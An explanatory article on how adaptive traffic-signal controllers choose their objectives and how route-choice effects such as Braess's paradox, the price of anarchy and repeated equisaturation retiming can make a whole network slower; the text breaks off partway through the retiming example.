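# Specifying objectives for AI that optimizes shared urban systems

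## What a city-scale optimizer does and what its objective says

Cities use software to run many shared systems, including traffic signals, freeway entrance meters, route guidance and transit timetables. Much of this software is adaptive, meaning it measures changing conditions and adjusts its own settings in response, every few seconds in the case of a traffic signal. An adaptive controller chooses between settings by minimizing or maximizing a quantity, such as total delay, queue length or the number of vehicles that get through. That quantity, together with any limits on the controller, is its objective. Engineers write the objective in advance, and the controller applies it thousands of times a day without anyone reviewing the individual choices.

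Traffic signals are the oldest and best documented case. Computers began to control urban signals in the early 1960s, and about 250 such systems were running by the start of the 1980s, according to *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), the report that introduced the British system of that name. SCATS, which the state government of New South Wales in Australia owns, is now installed at more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities, according to its *Who We Are* page.

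Writing an objective for such a system is difficult because the system is shared. Vehicles that clear one junction arrive at the next. When a road becomes quicker, more drivers start using it. Bus passengers and pedestrians wait at the same lights as car drivers, whether or not the software counts them. An objective that makes sense for one junction can therefore leave the city as a whole worse off.

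### Cycle, split and saturation

A traffic signal repeats a sequence of greens, one for each group of movements that can safely go together. One full run of the sequence is a cycle, typically 40 to 120 seconds long. The green split is the share of the cycle that each approach receives. Where junctions are close together, the offset also matters. The offset is when in the cycle a junction's green begins, measured against a clock it shares with its neighbors. With good offsets, a group of vehicles that leaves one signal on green also reaches the next on green.

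While the light is green and a queue is waiting, vehicles cross the stop line at a fairly steady rate, called the saturation flow. If that rate is 1,800 vehicles an hour, an approach with 30 seconds of green in a 60-second cycle has a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour. If 720 vehicles arrive each hour, the degree of saturation is 720/900, or 80 percent. With arrival flow q, saturation flow s, green time g and cycle length C, the degree of saturation is qC/(sg). Hunt and colleagues put the desirable maximum at about 90 percent, because serious congestion becomes likely as the figure nears 100.

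Lengthening the traffic-light cycle raises capacity, because each change of lights wastes a few seconds and there are fewer changes per hour. It also makes red lights longer, so no cycle length is best for everybody, even at a single junction in light traffic.

### How the controllers set the lights

Before adaptive control, engineers surveyed the traffic, calculated a few fixed signal plans for different times of day and ran them until the next survey. The plans became outdated as traffic patterns changed. SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) replaced them with one plan that it continuously adjusts by small amounts. Its detectors sit at the upstream end of each street, so they register a vehicle well before it reaches the stop line. The computer adds the usual driving time to work out when each group of vehicles will arrive, then predicts the queue.

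Three optimizers then use the predictions. A few seconds before each change of lights, the split optimizer compares changing early, on schedule or late, and picks the option with the lowest maximum degree of saturation among the approaches to that junction, subject to minimum green times. Once per cycle, the offset optimizer tests whether to shift the whole junction's timing earlier or later. It compares a performance index, the sum of the predicted queues on the adjoining streets, to which engineers can add a weighted count of stops. The cycle optimizer lengthens or shortens the common cycle of a group of junctions so that the busiest one runs at about 90 percent saturation. The British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) lists small steps of 1 to 4 seconds for splits, 4 for offsets and 4, 8 or 16 for the cycle. In a network of 50 junctions,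 Hunt and colleagues expected some 6,000 split decisions an hour, about two-thirds of which would leave the timing unchanged.

A city that installs SCOOT gets three objectives, which are not guaranteed to agree. SCOOT sets splits to minimize the worst saturation, offsets to minimize queues, and the cycle length to track a target.

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, puts its detectors at the stop line and calculates the degree of saturation from the gaps between vehicles. McCann's *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* gives the formula as (g − (T − nt))/g, where g is the green time, T the total gap time the detector recorded, n the number of vehicles, and t the average gap at the heaviest flow the detector has ever registered. T − nt is the unused green time. If 12 vehicles cross in 30 seconds of green with 18 seconds of gaps, and the gap at heaviest flow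 is 1 second, then 6 seconds went unused and the degree of saturation is 24/30, or 80 percent.

From there SCATS tests small changes to the split. In McCann's example, phase A has 56 percent of the cycle and is 82 percent saturated, while phase B has 44 percent and is 70 percent saturated. Moving three points of green from B to A gives predicted saturations of 78 and 75 percent, the most even of the options tested, so SCATS adopts that split for the next cycle. Engineers call this rule equisaturation, or EQUISAT in SCATS. SCOOT's split rule tends toward a similar result, because whenever one approach is more saturated than the other, moving a second of green to it lowers the maximum saturation. Equisaturation can fail across a network once drivers change route in response, even though it seems fair at a single junction.

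Some of the important choices in SCATS come before any optimization. In Dublin, only main-road approaches can trigger a longer cycle. Once the cycle passes a threshold that engineers set, every extra second goes to one favored phase, usually the main road's. Engineers can also multiply any approach's saturation reading by a factor, which makes that approach count for more or less.

Max-pressure control needs less tuning. *Throughput Optimal Distributed Traffic Signal Control* (Wongpiromsarn, Uthaicharoenpong and colleagues, 2014) adapted it from backpressure, a method for routing data through communication networks. For each movement through the junction, the controller subtracts the number of vehicles on the street ahead from the number on the street behind, then multiplies the difference by the number of vehicles that can cross in the next time slot (the saturation flow, if a queue is waiting).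 It adds up these products for each possible division of the green time and picks the division with the largest total. Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting to go east into a street that holds 15, and 12 are waiting to go north into a street that holds 2. If 10 can cross in either direction, eastbound scores 50 and northbound scores 100. The controller gives northbound the green, even though its queue is shorter, because the street ahead holds fewer vehicles.

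Each junction does this alone, using counts from its own streets, yet Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved that this maximizes throughput for the whole network. Specifically, max-pressure keeps queues from growing without limit at any level of traffic for which some control method could do so, except at the very edge of the network's capacity. Bounded queues can still be long, so the proof doesn't guarantee the least delay. It also assumes that streets have unlimited room for waiting vehicles, whereas real streets fill up and block the junction behind.

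Reinforcement learning dispenses with a hand-written timing rule. Engineers specify a reward, and a training program adjusts the controller by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, until it collects as much reward as it can. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained one for a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. Its inputs are the queue and the accumulated waiting time in each lane, the phase now showing green and how long that phase has lasted. Its only output is the length of the green, between 15 and 60 seconds. The order of the phases stays fixed. The reward at each step is

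w₁ × (vehicles served) − w₂ × (vehicles queuing) − w₃ × (waiting time)/10,

with all three weights at 0.3. Training ran through simulated 24-hour days, after which Alsaqabi froze the controller and tested it. Average delay came out 46 percent lower than with fixed timings and 34 percent lower than with a simpler controller that lengthens the green in proportion to the queue. Those are results for a single junction with no neighbors, in a simulator whose saturation flows were software defaults and whose vehicles were all cars. How such controllers behave when the reward is badly chosen, or when there are many of them, is a separate matter.

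### Objectives, proxies and the order of work

A city wants people to get where they are going quickly and safely, but detectors in the road cannot measure that. The controller instead optimizes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Degree of saturation is one proxy, and the Kuwait reward is another. Alsaqabi judged the controller mainly by average delay but trained it on vehicles served, queues and waiting time. A proxy can be a good choice, but engineers get used to it and stop noticing the gap between it and the goal in their daily work.

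The US Federal Highway Administration's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* describes one such gap. It notes that the method of balancing saturation "explicitly does not minimize delay". In its example, two streets cross, and three of the four approaches carry 1,000 cars each while the fourth carries 100. The busiest approach on each street has the same flow, so balancing saturation gives the two streets equal green time. But when the street with the 100-car approach has its green, 1,100 cars benefit and 2,000 wait. Minimizing delay would give the street with 2,000 cars close to two-thirds of the cycle, which could congest the 1,000-car approach on the other street. The two rules produce different timings for the same traffic, so someone has to choose between them.

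Federal guidance asks agencies to choose objectives before they work out signal timings. The *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) starts with goals, then moves to context and objectives, and only then to strategies and tactics. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) uses an eight-step process in which the first five steps define the outcome and timings are calculated later. It lists 15 possible objectives and cautions that some exclude others, since timings that suit pedestrians differ from timings that suit vehicles. FHWA's current web page, *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies*, also starts from an organization's goals and the mix of people who use the junction. None of this guidance binds a city, and the handbook carries a notice that it lacks the force of law.

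The right objective also changes with the traffic. According to FHWA, the aim in light traffic is to clear each queue in a single green. In moderate traffic, the aim is smooth and fair flow, and low delay is a good measure. When demand exceeds capacity, delay grows for as long as the excess lasts and the usual delay formulas stop working, so the remaining decision is where to hold the queues.

Engineers in Durham, North Carolina, discovered this by elimination at three signals beside Interstate 40. Timings meant to give drivers a run of greens on a 153-second cycle let queues back up onto the freeway. The engineers tried a 110-second cycle to get more vehicles through, which eased the side road somewhat but didn't clear the freeway queue, and a 150-second cycle also failed. In the fourth set of timings, with a 200-second cycle, they stopped trying to get more vehicles through and assigned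 green time so that queues would form where there was safe room for them. This cleared the queue from the freeway lanes, but long queues formed on Farrington Road, the cross street, instead.

### Three ways an objective can be local

A local objective counts only part of the network, part of the response, or some of the people affected. Most signal controllers' objectives are local in at least one of these ways, often for good practical reasons.

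**The objective covers one junction or a small area around it.** SCOOT's split optimizer treats each junction independently. Its offset optimizer also considers the streets immediately around a junction, and these small areas overlap. Hunt and colleagues thought it likely that a network would be near its best when every small area was near its own best, but said they could not be certain. Practitioners know that improving one junction can make another worse. The archived first edition of FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* tells engineers who adjust one junction to make sure they have not merely moved the problem to another. The later National Academies manual describes one way this happens, in which extra green time releases vehicles from an uncounted queue and they overload the next signal. SCOOT's developers later added a partial remedy called "gating", which holds traffic back on chosen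 streets once a critical street passes a set level of saturation. Operators used it to stop the one-way system in Kingston town centre from locking up.

**It assumes that people keep their routes.** All the controllers above take arriving traffic as given. They adjust when it changes, some within seconds, but they do not predict the changes that their own timings will cause. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state that a signal controller has no control over the route each driver picks.

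A user equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by changing route, so all the routes in use between the same two places take equally long. A system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time. The two generally differ because drivers choose routes based on their own travel time and ignore the delay they add for everyone else. At the system optimum, some drivers may be on a slower route than one they could switch to, so they have a reason to switch unless a toll, an instruction or a signal keeps them there. Signal timings that are best for this morning's routes may therefore lead drivers to change routes and settle into a new user equilibrium, in which those timings are no longer best or total travel time has gone up. An objective that accounts for this response would have to measure travel time after drivers have settled. Settling takes days or weeks,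 and the resulting travel time is much harder to calculate in real time.

**The objective counts only some people.** Signal analysis has traditionally measured vehicles, according to the National Academies manual. A vehicle count treats a vehicle carrying one person the same as one carrying sixty, and it omits people waiting on the sidewalk. More recent practice tries to include more people. Balke and colleagues want agencies to focus on moving people and goods "instead of just vehicles". The Traffic Advisory Leaflet *Integration of Pedestrian Traffic Signal Control within SCOOT-UTC Systems* (2009) describes facilities that British engineers added to help pedestrians at SCOOT junctions. According to TRL Software's *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique* page, the current version, SCOOT 7, can adapt to walking, cycling and public transport.

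A small calculation shows how much turns on the unit. A 60-second cycle serves a main road with 900 cars an hour, each carrying 1.2 people, and a side street with 30 buses an hour, each carrying 40. Let r be the main road's red time in seconds, so that the side street's red is 60 − r. A car that arrives at a random moment meets a red with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 on average, so the average delay is r²/120, which is the red time squared over twice the cycle. If the main road's traffic has weight w₁ and the side street's has weight w₂, the total to minimize is

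w₁r²/120 + w₂(60 − r)²/120,

and setting its derivative to zero gives r = 60 × w₂/(w₁ + w₂).

If the weights count vehicles, they are 900 for the main road and 30 for the side street, and the best red for the main road is about 2 seconds. A bus couldn't cross in that time, so a minimum green for the side street, say 7 seconds, applies instead. If the weights count people, they are 1,080 and 1,200, and the best red for the main road is about 32 seconds.

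| | Counting vehicles | Counting people |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road red | 7 s (the minimum binds) | 32 s |
| Average delay per car | 0.4 s | 8.5 s |
| Average delay per bus | 23.4 s | 6.5 s |
| Total vehicle delay in an hour | 18 vehicle-minutes | 131 vehicle-minutes |
| Total personal delay in an hour | 7.9 person-hours | 4.7 person-hours |

Each timing performs much better than the other by its own measure. The people-weighted timing multiplies vehicle delay by seven, but it saves travelers a combined total of about three hours of waiting in every hour of operation. In the vehicle-counting version, only the 7-second minimum protects bus passengers, and it is a limit on the optimizer rather than part of the quantity being minimized.

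The arithmetic leaves out the time a queue takes to clear after the light turns green, along with the seconds lost at each change. Clearance matters more on the busy road. If the main road has two lanes and a saturation flow of 3,600 cars an hour, allowing for clearance raises its delay by a third and brings the best people-weighted red down to about 27 seconds. (With one lane at 1,800 an hour, 28 seconds of green would not pass 900 cars, and the queue would grow all day.)

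A fixed split is also a crude way to help a bus that comes only every two minutes, in every other cycle. The side street in the example carries only buses, but on an ordinary street extra weight helps every vehicle equally. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet *Bus priority in SCOOT* (2000) notes this limit. Later versions of SCOOT can detect individual buses and adjust the lights for them, which cut delay by a further 3 to 5 seconds per bus at each junction in London trials, according to the 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet.

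## Network paradoxes: why better roads can make every trip slower

The controllers described so far don't account for drivers' route choices. The effect of these choices is easiest to see when signals and other controls stay fixed and only the drivers adjust. In the standard model, a fixed number of drivers make the trip, each road's travel time depends on how many vehicles use it, and every driver knows the travel times and takes the quickest route. Even in this simple model, a city can improve its only congested road without shortening anyone's trip, or build a new road and make every trip slower.

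### Improving the congested road

Thirty vehicles travel between the same two places by either of two roads. The long road takes 50 minutes however many vehicles use it. The short road takes 45 + x minutes, where x is the number of vehicles using it. At the user equilibrium, 5 vehicles take the short road and 25 take the long one, and every trip lasts 50 minutes. A sixth vehicle on the short road would need 51 minutes, so nobody switches.

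The city now improves the short road, and its travel time drops to 40 + x/2 minutes, which is faster than before at every level of traffic. If drivers kept their routes, the five on the short road would arrive in 42.5 minutes. But a driver on the long road can now save seven minutes by switching. Drivers keep switching until the short road carries 20 vehicles and its travel time reaches 50 minutes, so every trip again takes 50 minutes.

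Transport economists call this the Knight-Pigou-Downs paradox. If someone could assign the routes, the improvement would cut the lowest achievable total travel time from about 1,494 vehicle-minutes to 1,450. The actual total stays at 1,500 because drivers switch from the long road until the gain is gone. Drivers would save time only if the short road could carry all 30 vehicles in under 50 minutes, because nobody would then be left on the long road to switch.

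### Adding a road

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example in which adding a road makes every driver's trip slower. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) work through it in *The Braess Paradox*. Six vehicles travel from S to T, either through A or through B. The roads from S to A and from B to T are narrow, and the time to drive each is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of vehicles on it. The roads from S to B and from A to T are wide, and each takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per vehicle. Each route has one narrow road and one wide road, so the drivers split evenly, three to a route, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

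The city then builds a link from A to B that takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute per vehicle. A driver can now go from S to A to B to T, using only the two narrow roads and the new link. While the link is empty, the posted times on that route add up to 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes, so drivers on 83-minute trips have a reason to switch.

| | Through A only | Through B only | Over the new link |
|---|---|---|---|
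| The link opens | 3 vehicles, 83 min | 3 vehicles, 83 min | empty, 70 min |
| One driver leaves the B route | 3 vehicles, 93 min | 2 vehicles, 82 min | 1 vehicle, 81 min |
| One driver leaves the A route | 2 vehicles, 92 min | 2 vehicles, 92 min | 2 vehicles, 92 min |

The first driver to switch saves two minutes but becomes the fourth vehicle on the narrow road from S to A, so the three drivers already on the A route now need 93 minutes. One of them switches to the first driver's 81-minute route, which puts a fourth vehicle on the other narrow road. All three routes now take 92 minutes, nine more than before the new link opened. A third driver who tried the link would need 103 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 93, so nobody has a reason to switch.

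The old pattern is still physically possible, and it is still the system optimum. If a central planner assigned the routes, the new link would stay empty and every trip would take 83 minutes. Adding a road can never raise total travel time at the system optimum, because the planner can always leave the road empty.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. In the Braess network with the link, it is 92/83, or about 1.11. In the two-road example, it is 1,500/1,450, or about 1.03, after the city improves the short road.

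The economist Arthur Pigou described a simpler and more extreme case in 1920. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at the user equilibrium everyone takes it and everyone needs an hour. For any other split, the average travel time in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest where 2x − 1 = 0, at x = 1/2. The average is then 3/4 of an hour, and the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Nobody loses under the better pattern: half the drivers still take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes. But it doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the slow road could save nearly half an hour by switching.

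Marginal cost explains the gap. A driver who joins the second road spends x hours on it and also slows everyone already there, which adds another x hours in total. The marginal cost is therefore 2x, while the driver considers only x. For a road with travel time t(x), the marginal cost is t(x) + x·t′(x). Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, sets out the general rule: under mild conditions, the system optimum is the equilibrium that drivers would reach if each of them minimized marginal cost instead of travel time. (A toll equal to the second term would have that effect.)

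Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any network, however large, if every road's travel time has the form ax + b with a and b not negative. A short argument shows where the number comes from. Let f be the flow on a road at the user equilibrium and g its flow at the system optimum, and let E and S be the two total travel times. Freeze every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Each driver is already on a quickest route at those times, so moving everyone to the system-optimal routes cannot lower the total:

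E ≤ Σ(af + b)g = S + Σa(f − g)g.

For a given f, the product (f − g)g is largest at g = f/2, where it equals f²/4. The last sum is therefore at most Σaf²/4, and Σaf² is at most E. So E ≤ S + E/4, which gives E ≤ 4S/3.

The same bound limits Braess's paradox. The old traffic pattern is still possible after a road opens, so in a network of this kind one new road can raise total travel time by at most a third.

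Travel time on real roads follows a steeper curve than ax + b. Traffic slows only slightly until a road is nearly full, and then a few more vehicles cause long delays. In the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, which planners normally use, delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. Suppose Pigou's second road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. At the user equilibrium, everyone still takes that road and needs an hour. At the system optimum, a third of the drivers take the slow road, and the other two-thirds arrive in 12 minutes. The average drops to 28 minutes, so trips at the user equilibrium take about 2.15 times as long as at the optimum. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives this ratio as the worst case for the planners' formula. As the exponent increases, the ratio grows without limit.

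Roughgarden and Tardos found a weaker guarantee that holds for travel-time curves of any shape, as long as travel time never falls as traffic rises. Total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most the optimal total for twice as much traffic. Roughgarden also showed that a complicated street plan does not make the worst case worse, since two parallel roads are enough to produce it for each common family of travel-time curves.

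Estimates for real cities are well below these limits. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used travel records from thousands of Singapore students and put the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated the ratio for the main roads of Boston, London and New York and found peaks of 1.30, 1.24 and 1.28. Those peaks are rough, because their model sends all traffic from one origin to one destination and its delay formula uses a tenth power. In artificial networks they also tested, the average ratio returned to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic.

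### How common the paradox is

Braess's example, with six vehicles and a few convenient numbers, proves little about a city. Even in his network, the effect depends on the amount of traffic. With two vehicles, the new link shortens the trip from 61 minutes to 52. With six, it lengthens the trip from 83 minutes to 92. With ten, nobody uses the link, because the old routes take 105 minutes and the route over it would take 110.

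If demand can include fractions of a vehicle, the link makes trips slower when demand is between about 2.58 and 8.89 vehicles. Without the link, a demand of d vehicles takes 50 + 5.5d minutes. In light traffic everyone uses the link and takes 10 + 21d minutes, which is longer once d passes 2.58. Drivers stop using the link at a d of 8.89, when a trip over it would take 10 + 10d minutes even if the link were empty, no quicker than the old routes. Pas and Principio derived this range in 1997, according to Nagurney and Nagurney, and later work found that the paradox also disappears at high demand in more general networks. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, proved a related result for networks with one origin, one destination and travel times of the form ax + b. Any set of routes that causes the paradox at one level of traffic must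 help drivers at some lower level, so a street that slows rush-hour traffic may still shorten trips at night.

Whether the paradox can occur also depends on the network's layout. It cannot occur between one origin and one destination if the network consists only of pieces joined end to end or side by side. The link from A to B breaks that pattern because it bridges two parallel routes. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) reviews proofs that any network containing such a bridge will show the paradox for some choice of travel times and demand. Most street plans contain many bridges, so few cities can rule it out from the map alone. Checking whether a particular network has the paradox at its actual travel times is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network.

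Two results about how common the paradox is are less alarming than they sound. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill concluded that a new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. *We should be testing street removal* (jefftk, 2012) quotes a 1990 version of this claim, that a new street in a congested network "probably makes things worse at least half the time". But Verbree and Cherukuri point out that the 1983 result assumes drivers use the same old routes whether or not the new one is open, an assumption they call limiting. In 2006 Valiant and Roughgarden showed that the paradox becomes almost certain in random networks as they grow. This means that a large random network has some set of roads whose removal would help at some level of traffic, but it doesn't show whether a given new street would do harm.

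Counts of individual roads give much lower figures. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (Lu and Miller, 2026) examined rectangular grids of identical one-way streets, with traffic entering at one corner and leaving at the opposite one. It tested every link that could be added to grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks. At most 4.1 percent of the links could cause the paradox at any travel times, and none could on square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks. The harmful links go forward in one direction of the grid and back in the other, while links that go forward in both directions never cause the paradox. A grid of identical streets may be unusually resistant to the paradox, though, since Braess's example depends on a contrast between narrow and wide roads.

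Youn and colleagues removed one road at a time from their models of three cities. Closing any one of 6 roads out of 246 in Boston, 7 out of 217 in London or 12 out of 319 in New York reduced travel time. These roads made up between 2 and 4 percent of each network, and closing any of the others generally made trips slower. The researchers deliberately chose bad traffic levels; for Boston, they used the level where the price of anarchy peaked. They caution that a different origin and destination could change which closures help.

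All of these results come from models in which traffic has already settled. *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates individual vehicles that accelerate, brake and queue at stop signs on a grid of six junctions. Each vehicle took the route with the lowest predicted time, given the current positions and speeds of the others, much as a driver with a navigation app would. An added street shortened trips in light traffic, but above a critical level of traffic it lengthened them by up to 21 percent and cut the number of vehicles getting through by up to 7.4 percent. In heavy traffic, the streets leading to and from the added street filled up, so it carried fewer vehicles than in moderate traffic.

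The paradox therefore does not depend on a simple formula or on perfect equilibrium. However, Zhuang and colleagues built their grid to resemble Braess's network, and some of its settings are unusual for a city, such as a speed limit of 126 km/h on the added street, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often the paradox occurs on ordinary streets. Laboratory experiments can test whether people switch routes as the model assumes.

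### Power grids

An extra line can also harm an electric grid, even though a grid has no drivers choosing routes. Physical laws determine how current divides among the lines, and that division may not be the best one for the network. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a mechanical version built from springs and strings. A weight hangs from two springs joined end to end by a short, taut string, with longer strings hanging slack beside them. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the slack strings tighten and the springs then share the load side by side.

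In a grid, a new line changes the flow on other lines and may overload some of them. In the extreme case, the whole network stops functioning, according to *Predicting Braess' Paradox in Supply and Transport Networks* (2022). *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) reports simulations of random supply networks in which harmful links were common in every type of layout tested, but large effects were extremely rare in a network of 196 nodes compared with one of 16. If roads resemble these models, a big city may have many streets that do slight harm but very few whose closure would make a noticeable difference.

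The grid results also show that the paradox doesn't require selfish behavior. It can occur in any network that settles by a rule other than minimizing the total.

### The street-closure stories

Writers on the paradox often cite road closures in New York, Stuttgart and Seoul as real examples. The best known is 42nd Street in Manhattan, which the city's transportation commissioner closed for Earth Day in April 1990. Many people expected gridlock, but traffic flowed better than usual, according to a *New York Times* report by Gina Kolata that December, which Alvarez retells in *Want less traffic?* Kolata suggested only that this might be a case of Braess's paradox.

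Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, so a comparison with ordinary weekday traffic would mean little. Drivers had also heard about the closure and could stay away. A single day gives them no time to try the alternatives and settle into the new equilibrium that the theory describes.

Stuttgart added a street to relieve its center, congestion got worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street again. This reversal is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. The story comes from a 1969 book by W. Knödel, whose 1967 seminar had inspired Braess's paper. In Seoul, traffic reportedly improved in 1999 when one of three main tunnels closed for maintenance, and again after the city began to remove a six-lane highway in 2003. But Seoul also reorganized its bus services in 2004, so the effect of removing the highway is hard to isolate. Nagurney and Nagurney, who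 collect these cases, give no travel times for any of them and note that many such accounts come from the popular press.

A rival explanation, with more data behind it, is that some trips disappear when a road closes, as people travel at other times, take the train, combine errands or stay at home. A review of schemes that reduced road space in Britain and elsewhere, reproduced by the campaign site World Carfree Network, found that traffic on the affected roads fell by 41 percent on average in the cases with complete traffic information. Less than half of that traffic reappeared on other roads or at other times, leaving a net reduction of 25 percent. The results varied widely, and the average gives every scheme equal weight. Still, a drop of that size could speed up the surrounding streets without Braess's paradox. The paradox requires the same number of trips between the same places to become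 faster, so testing for it in a city would require both trip counts and travel times, from before a closure and after drivers have adjusted.

Researchers have described these cases with more certainty as they repeat them. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) states that the paradox "has been observed empirically" in New York, Boston and Seoul, but the well-known Boston result comes from a computer model by Youn and colleagues, not a real street closure. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper about planning software, lists Seoul, New York and Stuttgart and refers readers to Wikipedia for more information. Tittel, in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, more cautiously calls the phenomenon rarely witnessed in street networks. The theory is secure and the city models make the paradox plausible, but these closures do not establish that it has happened on a real street.

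### Judging a road by its own figures

The theory matters for writing objectives even if harmful roads are uncommon, because the usual measures of a single road would not detect one. In the Knight-Pigou-Downs example, traffic on the improved road rises from 5 vehicles to 20, which looks like a success. In the Braess example, a third of the drivers use the new link, and both wide roads become slightly faster, at 52 minutes instead of 53, while the narrow roads slow from 30 minutes to 40. A controller responsible only for the link or the wide roads would meet its objective while every trip got longer.

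A road can attract traffic even when it saves nobody time and makes some trips slower. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, includes a network in which each road carries up to 2,000 vehicles an hour without delay, and a queue forms when more arrive. Every hour, 1,500 drivers go from town 2 to town 3 on a road that takes 30 minutes when it is clear. Another 1,500 go from town 1 to town 3, either directly in 60 minutes or through town 2, which takes 45 minutes if there is no queue. Drivers from town 1 divert through town 2 until the shared road is full, at 500 diverted vehicles an hour, and the queue there grows until it adds 15 minutes. The diversion then also takes 60 minutes, so it saves them no time, while the drivers from town 2 need 45 minutes instead of 30. Closing the road between towns 1 and 2 would save the drivers from town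 2 15 minutes each, or 375 vehicle-hours every hour, without changing anyone else's travel time.

Gastner, who co-wrote the Boston study, told Scientific American that "selfish drivers optimize a wrong function". A controller that improves each road's own delay or throughput also optimizes the wrong function. A safer test is total travel time across the whole network after drivers have chosen their routes again, and it must cover the range of traffic the network will carry. In Braess's network, a controller that opened the link for two vehicles and closed it for six would save nine minutes per trip in the first case and avoid adding nine in the second. Traffic on the link doesn't show when to close it, because drivers choose the link in both cases.

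## When signals adapt and drivers change route in response

In Braess's network, a signal that made drivers wait on the new link would shorten every trip. If it held each vehicle there for 13 minutes, nobody would use the link and trips would drop from 92 minutes back to 83. Smith (2009), in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks*, calculates that each minute cut from that 13-minute wait adds 9/13 of a minute, about 42 seconds, to every trip. An adaptive controller built to minimize waiting at that signal would cut the wait to zero, and trips would take 92 minutes again.

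Signals at an ordinary junction can cause a similar problem even when no road is opened or closed. The controller divides green time among the approaches, which changes how long each route takes. Some drivers change route in response, and the controller measures the new flows and divides the green time again. Smith, a mathematician at the University of York, credits R. E. Allsop with first pointing out, in 1974, that anyone optimizing signals has to take route choice into account. Maher and Akçelik (1975), in *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy*, warned that continually optimizing signal plans could gradually make a network worse. Smith (1979), in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example*, described a network that loses much of its capacity under the standard method of setting signals. Dickson (1981), in *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*,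 gave another example in which a seemingly reasonable way of retiming signals does harm.

### Balancing two roads

A version of Smith's example with round numbers shows how the loss happens. Two roads of equal length lead from the same place to the same signal, and each takes 1 minute to drive without a wait. The narrow road has a saturation flow of 30 vehicles a minute, and the wide road has 60. In total, 35 vehicles set out every minute. The signal cycle is 60 seconds, and the example ignores the time lost when the lights change. The junction could carry 60 vehicles a minute if the wide road had all the green time. Each second of green moved to the narrow road lowers that capacity by half a vehicle a minute.

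The delay at the signal follows a formula that F. V. Webster published in Britain in 1958. In minutes per vehicle, it is

d = (9/20) × [C(1 − g)²/(1 − x/s) + X²/(x(1 − X))],

where C is the cycle length, g the share of green, x the flow, s the saturation flow and X the degree of saturation. The first term is the ordinary wait for a red light. The second comes from the queues that form because vehicles arrive irregularly, and it grows without limit as X approaches 1.

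The signal starts with 48 seconds of green for the narrow road and 12 for the wide one. Drivers settle into a user equilibrium in which both roads take 2.11 minutes. The narrow road is then 98.2 percent saturated and the wide road 95.3 percent, so an engineer (or an adaptive controller) following the equisaturation rule moves about a third of a second of green to the narrow road. If everyone kept to their routes, the narrow road would now take 1.84 minutes and the wide one 2.93. But about 12 drivers an hour switch to the narrow road, which makes the two times equal again, at 2.26 minutes. The narrow road is again more saturated than the wide one, so the rule requires another retiming.

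| Retimings | Green, narrow / wide (s) | Vehicles per minute, narrow / wide | Degree of saturation, narrow / wide | Junction capacity (vehicles per minute) | Trip time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 / 12 | 23.6 / 11.4 | 98.2% / 95.3% | 36.0 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 48.3 / 11.7 | 23.8 / 11.2 | 98.4% / 95.9% | 35.9 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 49.1 / 10.9 | 24.3 / 10.7 | 99.1% / 97.7% | 35.5 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 49.5 / 10.5 | 24.7 / 10.3 | 99.6% / 98.9% | 35.3 | 5.11 |
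| 20 | 49.88 / 10.12 | 24.91 / 10.09 | 99.88% / 99.71% | 35.1 | 16.58 |
| 50 | 49.998 / 10.002 | 24.998 / 10.002 | 99.998% / 99.995% | 35.0 | 856 |

Drivers keep moving to the narrow road because the busier approach has the shorter wait when both are equally saturated. Its red is shorter, and the second term of Webster's formula is smaller when x is larger. The narrow road carries more than twice as much traffic as the wide one, so it becomes the quicker choice every time the controller equalizes saturation. Drivers who take it raise its saturation, and the controller then gives it more green time.

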